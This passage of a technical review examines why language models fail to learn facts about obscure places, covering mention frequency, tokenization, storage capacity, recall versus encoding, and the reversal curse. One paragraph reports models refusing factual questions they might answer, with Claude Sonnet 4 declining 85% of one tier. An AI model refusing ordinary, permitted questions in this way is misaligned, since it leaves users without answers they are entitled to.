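The law also held when the researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts in English, with predictions off by 8.0% on average. In one task, the model had to name the place where an event happened. A typical set had five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and models tended to answer Dubai every time. Because the places had no connection with the events, a model that had not memorised the Istanbul sentence had no better guess than Dubai. Questions about real places usually contain more clues to the answer.

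Zhang and colleagues also give examples from ordinary models. When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, Alibaba's Qwen named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. "African" has the same role here as "Texas" in "Paris, Texas". When asked for famous homosexual marriages, the open model OLMo included Barack and Michelle Obama, although its training text mentioned heterosexual marriages less than four times as often as homosexual ones. These examples are hand-picked, and all the firm numbers come from experiments with invented facts.

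At least some of the suppressed knowledge is in the weights. Zhang and colleagues masked the words of a question one at a time to find the one that had too little influence on the model's answer, then boosted the answers that depended on that word. This raised Llama 2's score on their own test from 20.8% to 46.8% without further training. They also found that larger models suppress unpopular facts more, which is surprising because Badhe and colleagues cite work in which larger models lose less rare knowledge.

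### One place, many spellings

A small place may have few mentions in the training text, and variant spellings divide them further. The GeoNames entries that Truong and colleagues used list three to five alternative spellings per city. Even a small change in spelling can produce quite different tokens. Mistral's tokenizer has a token for "Hollywood" but splits "hollywood", as people type it into a search box, into hol·ly·wood. Tokenizers that keep "Emily" whole may split "Emilee" into Emi·lee. The waterfall Raysko Praskalo is Райско пръскало in Bulgarian, and the two forms have no token in common. If the training text mentions it thirty times, ten in Cyrillic and ten in each of two Latin spellings, the model must learn three partly separate names from ten mentions each. Abbreviations can also be ambiguous, since "St" can stand for "Saint" or "Street".

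Models can undo some of this variation. When Kaplan and colleagues cut familiar words into arbitrary pieces, the best layer of Llama 2 matched more than 80% of them to the original word. With typing errors (a letter swapped, dropped or added), the figure fell to about 40%. All the words were common enough to have their own token, so obscure names probably do worse. Badhe and colleagues cite a similar loss for messages in Indian languages, which models handled less well in Latin letters than in the native script, even when they seemed to understand what the writer wanted. None of these tests involved places, so one can only guess how much having three spellings harms a model's representation of a village.

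### Digits

Coordinates are a special case because almost any string of digits is possible, and the tokenizer splits them without regard to what they measure. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common schemes. Qwen and the early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *IGC* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 groups digits in threes from the left.

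Under this rule, Beijing railway station's latitude, 39.9023, becomes 39 · . · 902 · 3. The subway stop just to the north, at 39.9036, becomes 39 · . · 903 · 6. The tokens 902 and 903 start out as unrelated as 902 and 117, so the model has to learn from other text that 903 comes just after 902. Rounding makes this worse, because nearly the same latitude can be written as 39.9, 39.90 or 39.902, each with a different token after the decimal point (9, 90 or 902).

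Single digits avoid this problem, since nearby coordinates usually begin with the same tokens, but two close coordinates can still differ in several digits. The latitudes 39.899 and 39.900, for example, are about 110 metres apart and differ in three. *HF-SID* (2026), which is about recommending places to users, gives the similar example of 399 and 400, and replaces each digit with a value that changes smoothly. It also converts latitude and longitude to positions in metres, because equal differences in degrees don't mean equal distances. A degree of longitude is about 111 kilometres at the equator and 85 in Beijing. *Hi-Token* (2026), which is about positions in images, writes each coordinate as separate tokens for hundreds, tens and ones, so 470 to 479 share their first two tokens and training on one of them helps with the others.

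Splitting numbers into tokens measurably harms arithmetic. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added much more accurately when commas forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right, as in 11,831,536, rather than from the left, as in 118·315·36. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still calls the problem "a persistent bottleneck". Yet GPT-5.1 computes distances between coordinates almost perfectly, so a strong model can learn the place value of digits. Splitting plausibly also makes coordinates harder to memorise, though this is a conjecture, because if a model treats 902 and 903 as unrelated, knowing where the station is would help it little in placing the subway stop.

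## Why are facts about rare places not learned, and does a larger model learn them?

Even a name that the tokenizer keeps in one piece teaches a model little if it almost never appears in the training text, and most names almost never appear. The number of times people write about things roughly follows a power law. If the things are ranked from most to least mentioned, the number of mentions at rank k is proportional to

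$$k^{-a},$$

where the exponent a sets how steeply mentions fall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found an exponent of 1.23 when they ranked 65,026 research topics by number of publications. Suppose that places follow the same curve and that the thousandth most famous place has a million mentions, which is an invented figure. The millionth place would then have about 200 mentions, and the 40 millionth about two. Researchers call this low end of the curve the long tail, and nearly all of Baidu's 40 million POIs must lie in it.

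Texts that mention a place also have to state the fact for a model to learn it. Li compared questions about the names of things in Wikidata with questions about the year they were founded or opened. For things with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of the names and 47% of the years right. For things with articles in one to five editions, they got 30% and 26%. Fame helps a model learn a bridge's name much more than its opening year, because most texts about the bridge leave the year out.

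Questions about when places were founded were the hardest of the nine kinds Li lists. Models did 31 percentage points worse on them than the places' prominence would predict, though there were only 44 such questions. Li's explanation is that a town's founding date usually appears in one section of its Wikipedia article, while other texts mention the town when covering its weather, sports teams or trains. Those texts rarely contain coordinates either.

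### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model's knowledge of a fact depends on the number of relevant documents in its training text, in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. The models they studied are old now, but few later studies could search the training text, because most companies keep it private.

The researchers first used entity linking, which matches a name in a text to the right entry in a knowledge graph and so separates Florence in Italy from Florence in South Carolina. They ran a linking program over 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then linked the names in two sets of trivia questions and counted the documents that contained both the subject of the question and its answer. For the question "In what city was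 the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

In a manual check of 300 of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. The counts are therefore probably about three times the number of documents that state the fact, but this error matters little because the counts range from one to over 100,000.

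Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The small models that Christoph and colleagues trained on Wikipedia showed the same pattern. Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting the documents that mention only the thing asked about, or only the answer. Among questions with fewer than five documents containing both, these counts no longer predicted accuracy. A model may therefore be no better at locating a café with hundreds of online reviews than one with none, unless the reviews also name its street.

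To check whether questions about rare facts are just harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered one of the two question sets when given the relevant text. People did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern.

To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, they also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a collection of web text. They then chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about the same on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the documents cause the accuracy for common facts. The test provides little evidence about rare facts, because the first model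 already got most of them wrong.

They think more text of the same kind would not help much, because a fact that is rare in one web collection tends to be rare in the others. When they ranked the questions by document count in each of the five collections, the rankings were very similar (correlations of 0.87 to 0.97).

Larger models did better, but accuracy improved slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in parameters. Extending this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people on these questions, though elsewhere in the paper they give 10<sup>15</sup> as an example. Neither number is very reliable, because the BLOOM models differ in size by a factor of only about 300, and 10<sup>18</sup> parameters is almost six million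 times the size of the largest. The estimate also assumes that the training text stays the same, but developers have since increased it greatly. Retrieving a relevant paragraph for the model improved accuracy far more than increasing its size did, with the largest gains on the rare questions.

### How many facts fit in a parameter?

A small model may also fail to learn rare facts because it lacks the capacity to store them. Capacity is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fact with N equally likely answers takes log₂ N bits to store, so identifying one of 1,024 districts takes 10 bits.

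Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, which comes to about 47 bits per person. They wrote these facts into short biographies, trained models from scratch on them, and calculated from each model's accuracy how many bits it must have stored. After enough training, the models always stored close to 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their size and across several common designs.

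Enough training meant about 1,000 exposures to each fact, in varied wording. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

Models can store far fewer facts when useful text is mixed with useless text. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which only one token in eight came from useful biographies. At 100 exposures to each biography, the models stored about a twentieth as many useful facts as they did without the useless text. At 1,000 exposures, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token at the start of every useful passage cut the twentyfold reduction to twofold, because the model learned which passages were worth storing. Web text resembles the case with few exposures and no special token, since the few sentences that give a shop's address are scattered among trillions of tokens about other things. A company that trains on its own map data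 can mark that data and repeat it as often as needed.

Other experiments give different capacities. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. This measures raw storage, since it counts any rise in the probability of the right token, even if the model would still guess wrongly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar procedure with its own models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

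In the experiment closest to training on a knowledge graph, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*) trained small models on random triples, with the subject and relation as input and the object as the answer. They showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times and looked for the smallest model that got every triple right. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, capacity was 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, which agrees well with Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

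Basareh and colleagues' headline result looks much more favourable, but it depends on giving every entity its own token. The width of their network (the length of its internal vectors) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could store many more. However, each token needs its own starting vector, and in the largest experiment these vectors made up 99% of the parameters. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and cannot grow in this way, so the figure of about 2 bits per parameter, counting all parameters, is more useful.

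Basareh and colleagues also found that models needed less capacity when some facts followed from others. In one set of triples, a third of the facts could be worked out by chaining two others, and a smaller model could learn the whole set. In the small graph around Beijing railway station, for example, a model wouldn't have to store separately that the station is in Beijing. Coordinates can less often be worked out from other facts.

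### Room for 40 million places

No published measurement shows how many parameters Baidu's 40 million POIs would take up, but the figure of 2 bits per parameter allows a rough estimate. Assume that the model already knows each POI's district, and that a district covers 1,000 square kilometres. A circle with a radius of 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, or 1/35 of the district, so locating a POI to within 3 kilometres takes log₂ 35, or about 5 bits. Locating it to within a 100-metre square, one of 100,000 in the district, takes about 17 bits.

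| | Within 3 km | In the right 100 m square |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for each POI | 5.1 | 16.6 |
| Bits for 40 million POIs | 210 million | 660 million |
| Parameters at 2 bits each (1,000 exposures) | 100 million | 330 million |
| Parameters at 1 bit each (100 exposures) | 210 million | 660 million |
| Parameters at 0.05 bits each (100 exposures, mostly useless text) | 4 billion | 13 billion |

The generic models that Baidu compared had about 110 million parameters. Even in the best case, storing the rough positions would take up nearly all of those parameters and leave no room for the Chinese language. Storing the finer positions would need a model three times as large.

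Real addresses are more regular than this estimate assumes. If a model has learned where a street runs and how its house numbers increase, it can place number 88 between numbers 80 and 100 without storing its position. Shops also cluster. If all the POIs in a district lie in a quarter of its area, each one needs 2 fewer bits, which saves 40 million parameters. But the estimate leaves out the parameters needed to tell 40 million names apart and to store anything else about each place, such as its type. The total could easily be several times too high or too low.

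A large modern model has enough capacity for these facts. Even the 13 billion parameters needed in the worst case are a small fraction of a model with a trillion. The number of exposures is a bigger problem. If a sentence about a POI is 30 tokens long, showing the model each of the 40 million POIs 1,000 times takes 1.2 trillion tokens. By comparison, Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens in total. A map company could train at least a small model this way on its own places, but the web does not contain 1,000 sentences about every pharmacy.

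Basareh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters. They think it is too high, because the researchers who made it trained on each fact only 50 to 200 times, and recall kept improving up to about 1,000 repetitions.

### What larger models know

The capacity experiments use invented facts. For real facts, the broadest evidence on model size comes from Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, published in April 2026 and since revised. Li sorted its questions into seven tiers of obscurity by putting each one to six models of increasing size, from one with 500 million parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest model that could answer it, and those that none could answer went into the seventh. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong. Over 500 of the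 questions come from Wikidata, and many ask when an institution, bridge or town was founded or built.

Li then put the questions to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. On the third tier, models with under a billion parameters scored close to zero, while the largest open models scored up to 97%. But on the seventh tier, a tenfold increase in size added only about 2 points. The best models scored 22% to 28% there, probably in part through lucky guesses.

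Li also asked whether newer models know more facts than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores on Li's factual questions rose by 0.13 points a month at a fixed size, which is within the margin of error of zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Better training methods have evidently improved models' reasoning without increasing how many facts they can store. For a map service, a newer generic model of the same size is therefore unlikely to know more towns.

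This result held up when Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) repeated the analysis of time in several ways in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on LessWrong. They never found a gain of any size. They did find problems with another part of the paper, in which Li had used the link between size and recall to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. When they re-ran the code, they found that it raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said that it did not. They also judged 131 of the 1,400 questions to be ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that no single estimate was honest, changed the scoring and removed some of the questions.

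The scores have other weaknesses. Five of the six models that defined the tiers are also among the 93, which favours them, though leaving out each model in turn hardly changed the fit. Some models also decline to answer questions that they might get right, so a low score may not mean that a model lacks the facts. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, where the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%.

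### Size and frequency together

Li's results show the effect of model size, while Kandpal and colleagues concentrate on frequency. Smith and colleagues combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service scored whether each reference existed and whether its title, authors, year and other details were right. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by one for relevance to the topic to get a quality between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded the checking service, but four human reviewers agreed with it on 94% of ratings, and it never accepted an invented reference as real.

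For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19),$$

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The curve has three parts. On the floor, a model recalls almost nothing and fills in a template. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were the same book with different years. On the ramp, quality rises steadily with both size and frequency, and models often find a real paper but get some of its details wrong. Near the ceiling, further increases bring little.

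The formula predicts the following scores for the most and the least common topic.

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The last row goes beyond the models used for the fit, but Smith and colleagues tested a model of that size, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It scored 0.90 on climate change, almost exactly as predicted, and 0.43 on rural school dropout, clearly worse than predicted. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rare topic, though the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> parameters is 20,000 times the 50 trillion figure. The questions and the target differ, but the gap is a reason not to rely on either estimate. In both sets of results, a larger model gains on common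 facts long before it gains on rare ones.

According to the formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as multiplying the publications on a topic by about 1,600. This probably understates how much repeating a fact helps. A topic with more publications also has more facts to learn, so 1,600 times as many publications don't mean 1,600 times as many mentions of each fact. Repeating the same fact many times, as in a training set generated from a map, should help more.

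Size and frequency together explain only 60% of the variation in quality, so the fit is also loose. Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's training text and used publication counts instead. They tested only English references, which follow a standard format and may be unusually common in training text. A model also chose which ten papers to list, so it could list those it had learned best, whereas a map user asks about one particular shop. The numbers in the formula are unlikely to hold for POIs, although a floor, a ramp and a ceiling seem plausible.

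### When nobody picks the question

All these tests depend on the researchers' choice of questions. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead asked models to list every fact they could about a subject, as triples. It tested 20 models on 500 subjects drawn at random from a set of 10,000 with Wikipedia articles. Another model then checked the triples against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages per subject. Precision is the share of a model's triples that these sources support, and recall is the share of the facts in the sources that the model produced.

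The best precision was 93%, but no model had a recall above 35%. Across ten open models, a score combining the two rose with the logarithm of model size (a correlation of 0.81). Training mattered too, since Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored lower than Gemma 3 with 12 billion. For a separate set of 100 locations, GPT-5.4 produced 21% of the facts in the sources, and 82% of the triples it produced were supported.

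Better-documented subjects did better here too, at least with stronger models. GPT-5.4 recalled 24% of the facts for the subjects with the fewest entries in Wikidata and 39% for those with the most. The much weaker Llama 4 Scout stayed below 9% in every group, which looks like the floor that Smith and colleagues describe. Even the obscure subjects in this test are better known than most POIs, because Giordano and Razniewski required a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata.

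The low recall is partly due to the method. The web pages contain noise and trivia that few people would list, and the checking model sometimes accepted only nearly identical wording. Models also stop before they have listed everything they can. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6's recall rose from 17% to 31%, mostly because it left fewer subjects blank and listed about twice as many triples. Its weights were the same, so they already stored many of the facts it had left out.

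## Are the missing facts absent from the model, or stored and hard to recall?

A model can fail to produce a fact that it has stored, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it reasoned less. A wrong answer may therefore mean that training never put the fact into the weights, or that the weights contain it but the question doesn't bring it out. Ordinary accuracy scores don't distinguish these cases, because both count as wrong.

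Absent facts and facts that are hard to recall need different remedies. If a model has not stored which district a town is in, its developers have to add training data or parameters. If it has, a better question, time to reason or a different kind of later training may be enough for the model to recall it.

### A test for stored facts

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but struggles to recall, using 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the answer, then either let it continue the text or asked it a question about the missing word. For example, the text from the article on the Scottish band Love and Money names three founding members and ends with "along with bassist", where the correct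 continuation is Bobby Paterson.

To test whether each model could also recall the fact without the article, they asked it four short questions. Two asked for the bassist in different wordings, and two gave Paterson's name and asked for the band. Each model answered every question eight times, and passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

A fact counted as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two tests that used the article's text, and as known only if it passed all four short questions. The models took the encoding tests without reasoning first, and answered the short questions both with and without reasoning.

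| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded nearly everything, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. In the Gemma family, larger models mostly stored more facts. As size increased, the share they had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share they had encoded but couldn't recall rose.

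The gap between encoding a fact and recalling it is widest for little-known subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their articles with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the first group and 99.5% of the second, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second. The difference in encoding between the two groups was much larger for small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

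Kandpal and colleagues found that models answer poorly when few documents contain the answer. Those rare facts may well have been absent from the models they tested, but some of them may be stored in a very large current model and hard to recall.

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It added 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro on the little-visited articles and 11 on the popular ones. Models with built-in reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had missed, but less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. They also became more consistent, which rules out the possibility that reasoning merely produces more varied guesses. Recalling these facts takes no chain of deductions, so reasoning most likely helps because its text mentions related things, which partly substitutes for the missing article.

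### How much of this is guesswork?

The gap between "encoded" and "known" comes partly from how they are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one question out of two, but as known only if it passes four out of four. A model that passed each question independently 90% of the time would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, which is close to the figures for the best models. Real passes are not independent, since a model that answers one wording usually answers the other, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

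A fairer comparison uses only the two questions that ask for the same answer as the article text. GPT-5 passed both for 83% of the facts it had encoded, compared with about 65% for all four questions. This roughly halves the share of encoded facts it failed to recall, from about 35% to 17%.

The article text may also help a model guess. The median text was 100 words long, and a model trained on many texts about Scottish music could name a plausible bassist from three bandmates, a city and a year. Calderon and colleagues used another model to discard facts that looked easy to guess. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma completed only 14% of the rest, so the text alone seldom reveals the answer, but this doesn't show how often a model with far broader knowledge could work it out. Testing a model on facts newer than its training text would measure this guessing directly, because the model could not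 have stored them.

*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) tested, without a long context, how fine-tuning affects facts a model could already produce. The model's score on open trivia questions fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but its multiple-choice score barely changed. When the researchers fed it the correct answer, the answer's first token was still its top prediction nearly as often as before. Recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing one, but lost facts would not easily explain a 19-point fall on one test and almost none on the other.

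*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to strengthen correct answers that the model had produced only occasionally. The training supplied no new facts, but direct recall became reliable. The method works only if the model sometimes produces the correct answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave the model the first token of the correct answer and compared the result with giving it the first token of a wrong answer of the same type. A model that can finish a name from its first token has evidently stored something about it.

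None of this shows that a model has stored shop addresses. Calderon and colleagues point out that Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts and that their results may not hold elsewhere. Even their "rare" facts come from Wikipedia articles of at least 50 words, and developers probably favour Wikipedia when they choose training text. A pharmacy's coordinates may never have appeared in a sentence.

The closest thing to an encoding test for coordinates is Truong and colleagues' question about a city's missing coordinate, on which the models averaged 8.3%. That figure could understate what the models have stored, because the prompt may not have resembled the records in the training text. But it is far below 95%, and most of the missing digits are probably absent from the models.

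### Memorised but impossible to extract

Real training text is too varied to show why a model might fail to recall a fact it has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore ran controlled experiments on invented people, as they did for their capacity estimates. They gave each of 100,000 people a six-sentence biography, with one fact per sentence. They pre-trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and tested them on the other half. The models had been trained on the second half's biographies, but not on any questions about them.

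A model trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

With five biographies per person, in different wordings and with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6%. It was only 41% with five wordings in a fixed order, and 70% with the same six sentences in five different orders.

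Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's activations at several points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had learned something closer to "the person born on this date, in this city, who went to this university, works at Meta" than "Anya works at Meta". A question that gives only Anya's name doesn't include the date, city or university. When the model had trained on varied biographies, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

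This is a problem for any method that turns database records into sentences with one template. If every sentence gives the name, the type of shop, the street and then the district, a model can lower its loss by linking the district to the street without linking it to the shop. It would then complete the record correctly but still fail when asked which district the shop is in.

It also makes the encoding test harder to interpret. A model that completes a Wikipedia paragraph may have linked the answer to that paragraph rather than to the subject. In that case the model has stored the fact, so it counts as "encoded", but the memory is of little use for answering questions.

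Allen-Zhu and Li found two ways to avoid rewriting everything. One was to include the questions about half the people in pre-training instead of saving them for fine-tuning. Accuracy on the other half then reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. The other was to add five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities. This raised accuracy on the original group from 4.4% to 86.8%, although that group's own text hadn't changed. Adding ordinary articles and books instead didn't help, so the added text had to have a similar form. The model evidently learned from the celebrities' varied biographies to attach facts to names in general.

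In the same study, a model trained by masked language modelling did worse. It learned birth dates and subjects of study but mostly failed on cities, universities and employers, even with varied text. When training hides only "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the easiest clue is the "WA" beside it, so the model links the two words to each other instead of to the person. ERNIE-GeoL could take the same shortcut, since it is a masked model and place names often have several words. Hiding the whole name at once should remove most of this shortcut.

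The models in these experiments were small and the people were invented. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the biographies, argues that small models trained on them store and use facts much as large language models do. Facts about famous people are easier to recall from real text than from one fixed biography, because pages about them vary in wording and order. A shop's entry usually keeps the same wording and order when it is copied from one directory to the next.

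### Questions asked backwards

Rewording a fact in training doesn't help a model answer questions that reverse the order of the training text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded 30 ways but always with the description before the name. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when asked for the name from the description, but 0.1% of the time when asked for the description from the name. When the name came first in training and the model was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one.

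The training loss explains this. Training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from A by changing what it associates with A, but doesn't require it to predict A from B. The model easily reverses the relation when both names are in the prompt, so the failure comes from what training stores, not from an inability to reason about the relation.

Berglund and colleagues found a weaker form of the effect when they asked GPT-4 about real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less certain because the researchers couldn't see GPT-4's training text.

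Allen-Zhu and Li got the same result with models trained from scratch on biographies. Given a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, the models could almost never give even the first name, regardless of model size or variety of wording. Accuracy improved only when the training text put some of those facts before the name. Some models could also give a full birth date, such as October 2, 1996, but not the year alone, because they had always produced the year after the month and day. A model that has learned coordinates as latitude followed by longitude might have the same trouble giving the longitude alone.

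Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as another failure of recall. Most of their models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose from four options, and the reversed multiple-choice questions were easier for nine of the 13 models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can answer these questions without having stored the reversed link. If the question names Bobby Paterson and offers four bands, the model can recall each band's bassist, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning may narrow the gap in the same way, by letting the model propose candidates and check them forwards.

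Several remedies exist, all of which change the training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and reversed, keeping names intact. They argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, because so many facts are rare and seldom appear in both orders. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a special kind of example to the training data is enough, even for next-word models.

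*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) looked inside models that had overcome the problem. They succeeded only when training had made them predict the first entity as well as the second, and they seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. On this account, a model has to learn "the station lies in Dongcheng" and "Dongcheng contains the station" separately, whereas a knowledge graph needs only one edge for both.

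### Learning how to answer a kind of question

A model may also fail because the question has an unfamiliar layout. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated this problem from learning the fact. They trained two copies of a small pre-trained model (410 million parameters) on the capitals of invented countries. One copy was trained only on statements, such as "The capital of A is B." The other was trained on the same facts in five layouts, including a question and answer, a short dialogue and "Capital of A: B." Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new countries, using only statements.

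Both copies could complete a statement about the new countries more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list item, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements scored 0.0% and the other scored 97.7%, although this training had not included that layout for either copy. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the first copy. The first stage of training therefore taught the second copy something about how to answer that carried over to facts it had not yet been trained on. The first stage worked nearly as well when it was about currencies, and fairly well even when it paired every country with the wrong capital.

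Jang and colleagues then showed directly that the facts were in the weights. They replaced the activations that the list item produced just before the answer with those from the statement. The score of the copy trained only on statements rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Activations from a statement about a different country worked almost as well, so the activations can't have carried the answer themselves. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model can hold a fact and be unable to give it, since the stored fact was the same in both tests.

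Earlier training on five layouts, however, helped little with some others, such as "X's capital is" (16.5%). A model pre-trained on more layouts should also have less trouble. Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 60% of the list items after training on statements alone. But even the 27-billion-parameter model in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* did much worse when a question's layout differed from that of its training text.

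### What an added fact needs

One sentence per place is therefore a poor way for a company to train its own map into a model, however often training repeats it. Ten sentences for each of Baidu's 40 million POIs, with five wordings in each of two directions, would come to about 12 billion tokens at 30 tokens a sentence. That is a small amount of text for one training pass, and the varied sentences can replace identical repetitions.

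In the experiments with celebrities and with layouts, varied text about some entities made facts about others usable, so a company might write many versions of the text for 100,000 well-known places and fewer for the rest. The ability to recall a fact in reverse doesn't seem to carry over in this way. Berglund and colleagues included other facts in both orders in the training text to teach their models the pattern, but the models still could not reverse facts that appeared in only one order. If users will ask which pharmacies are on a street as well as which street a pharmacy is on, the training text has to state the facts in both orders for every pharmacy.

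## How can a knowledge graph be built into pre-training?

Between 2019 and 2022, many researchers tried ways of building a graph into a model other than writing out every fact in many wordings. They put triples into the model's input, added parts to the network, or gave it a new training task. Nearly all started from BERT or RoBERTa, and they mostly tested the results on text classification, such as identifying the relation between two people in a sentence. Models of that size are obsolete, but the designs show what each method requires after training and how the model handles names missing from the graph.

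The sentence "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now" can illustrate each way of building a knowledge graph into pre-training. It comes from *K-BERT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), along with three triples about its two entities: Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple, Beijing is the capital of China, and Beijing is a city.

### Facts written into the sentence

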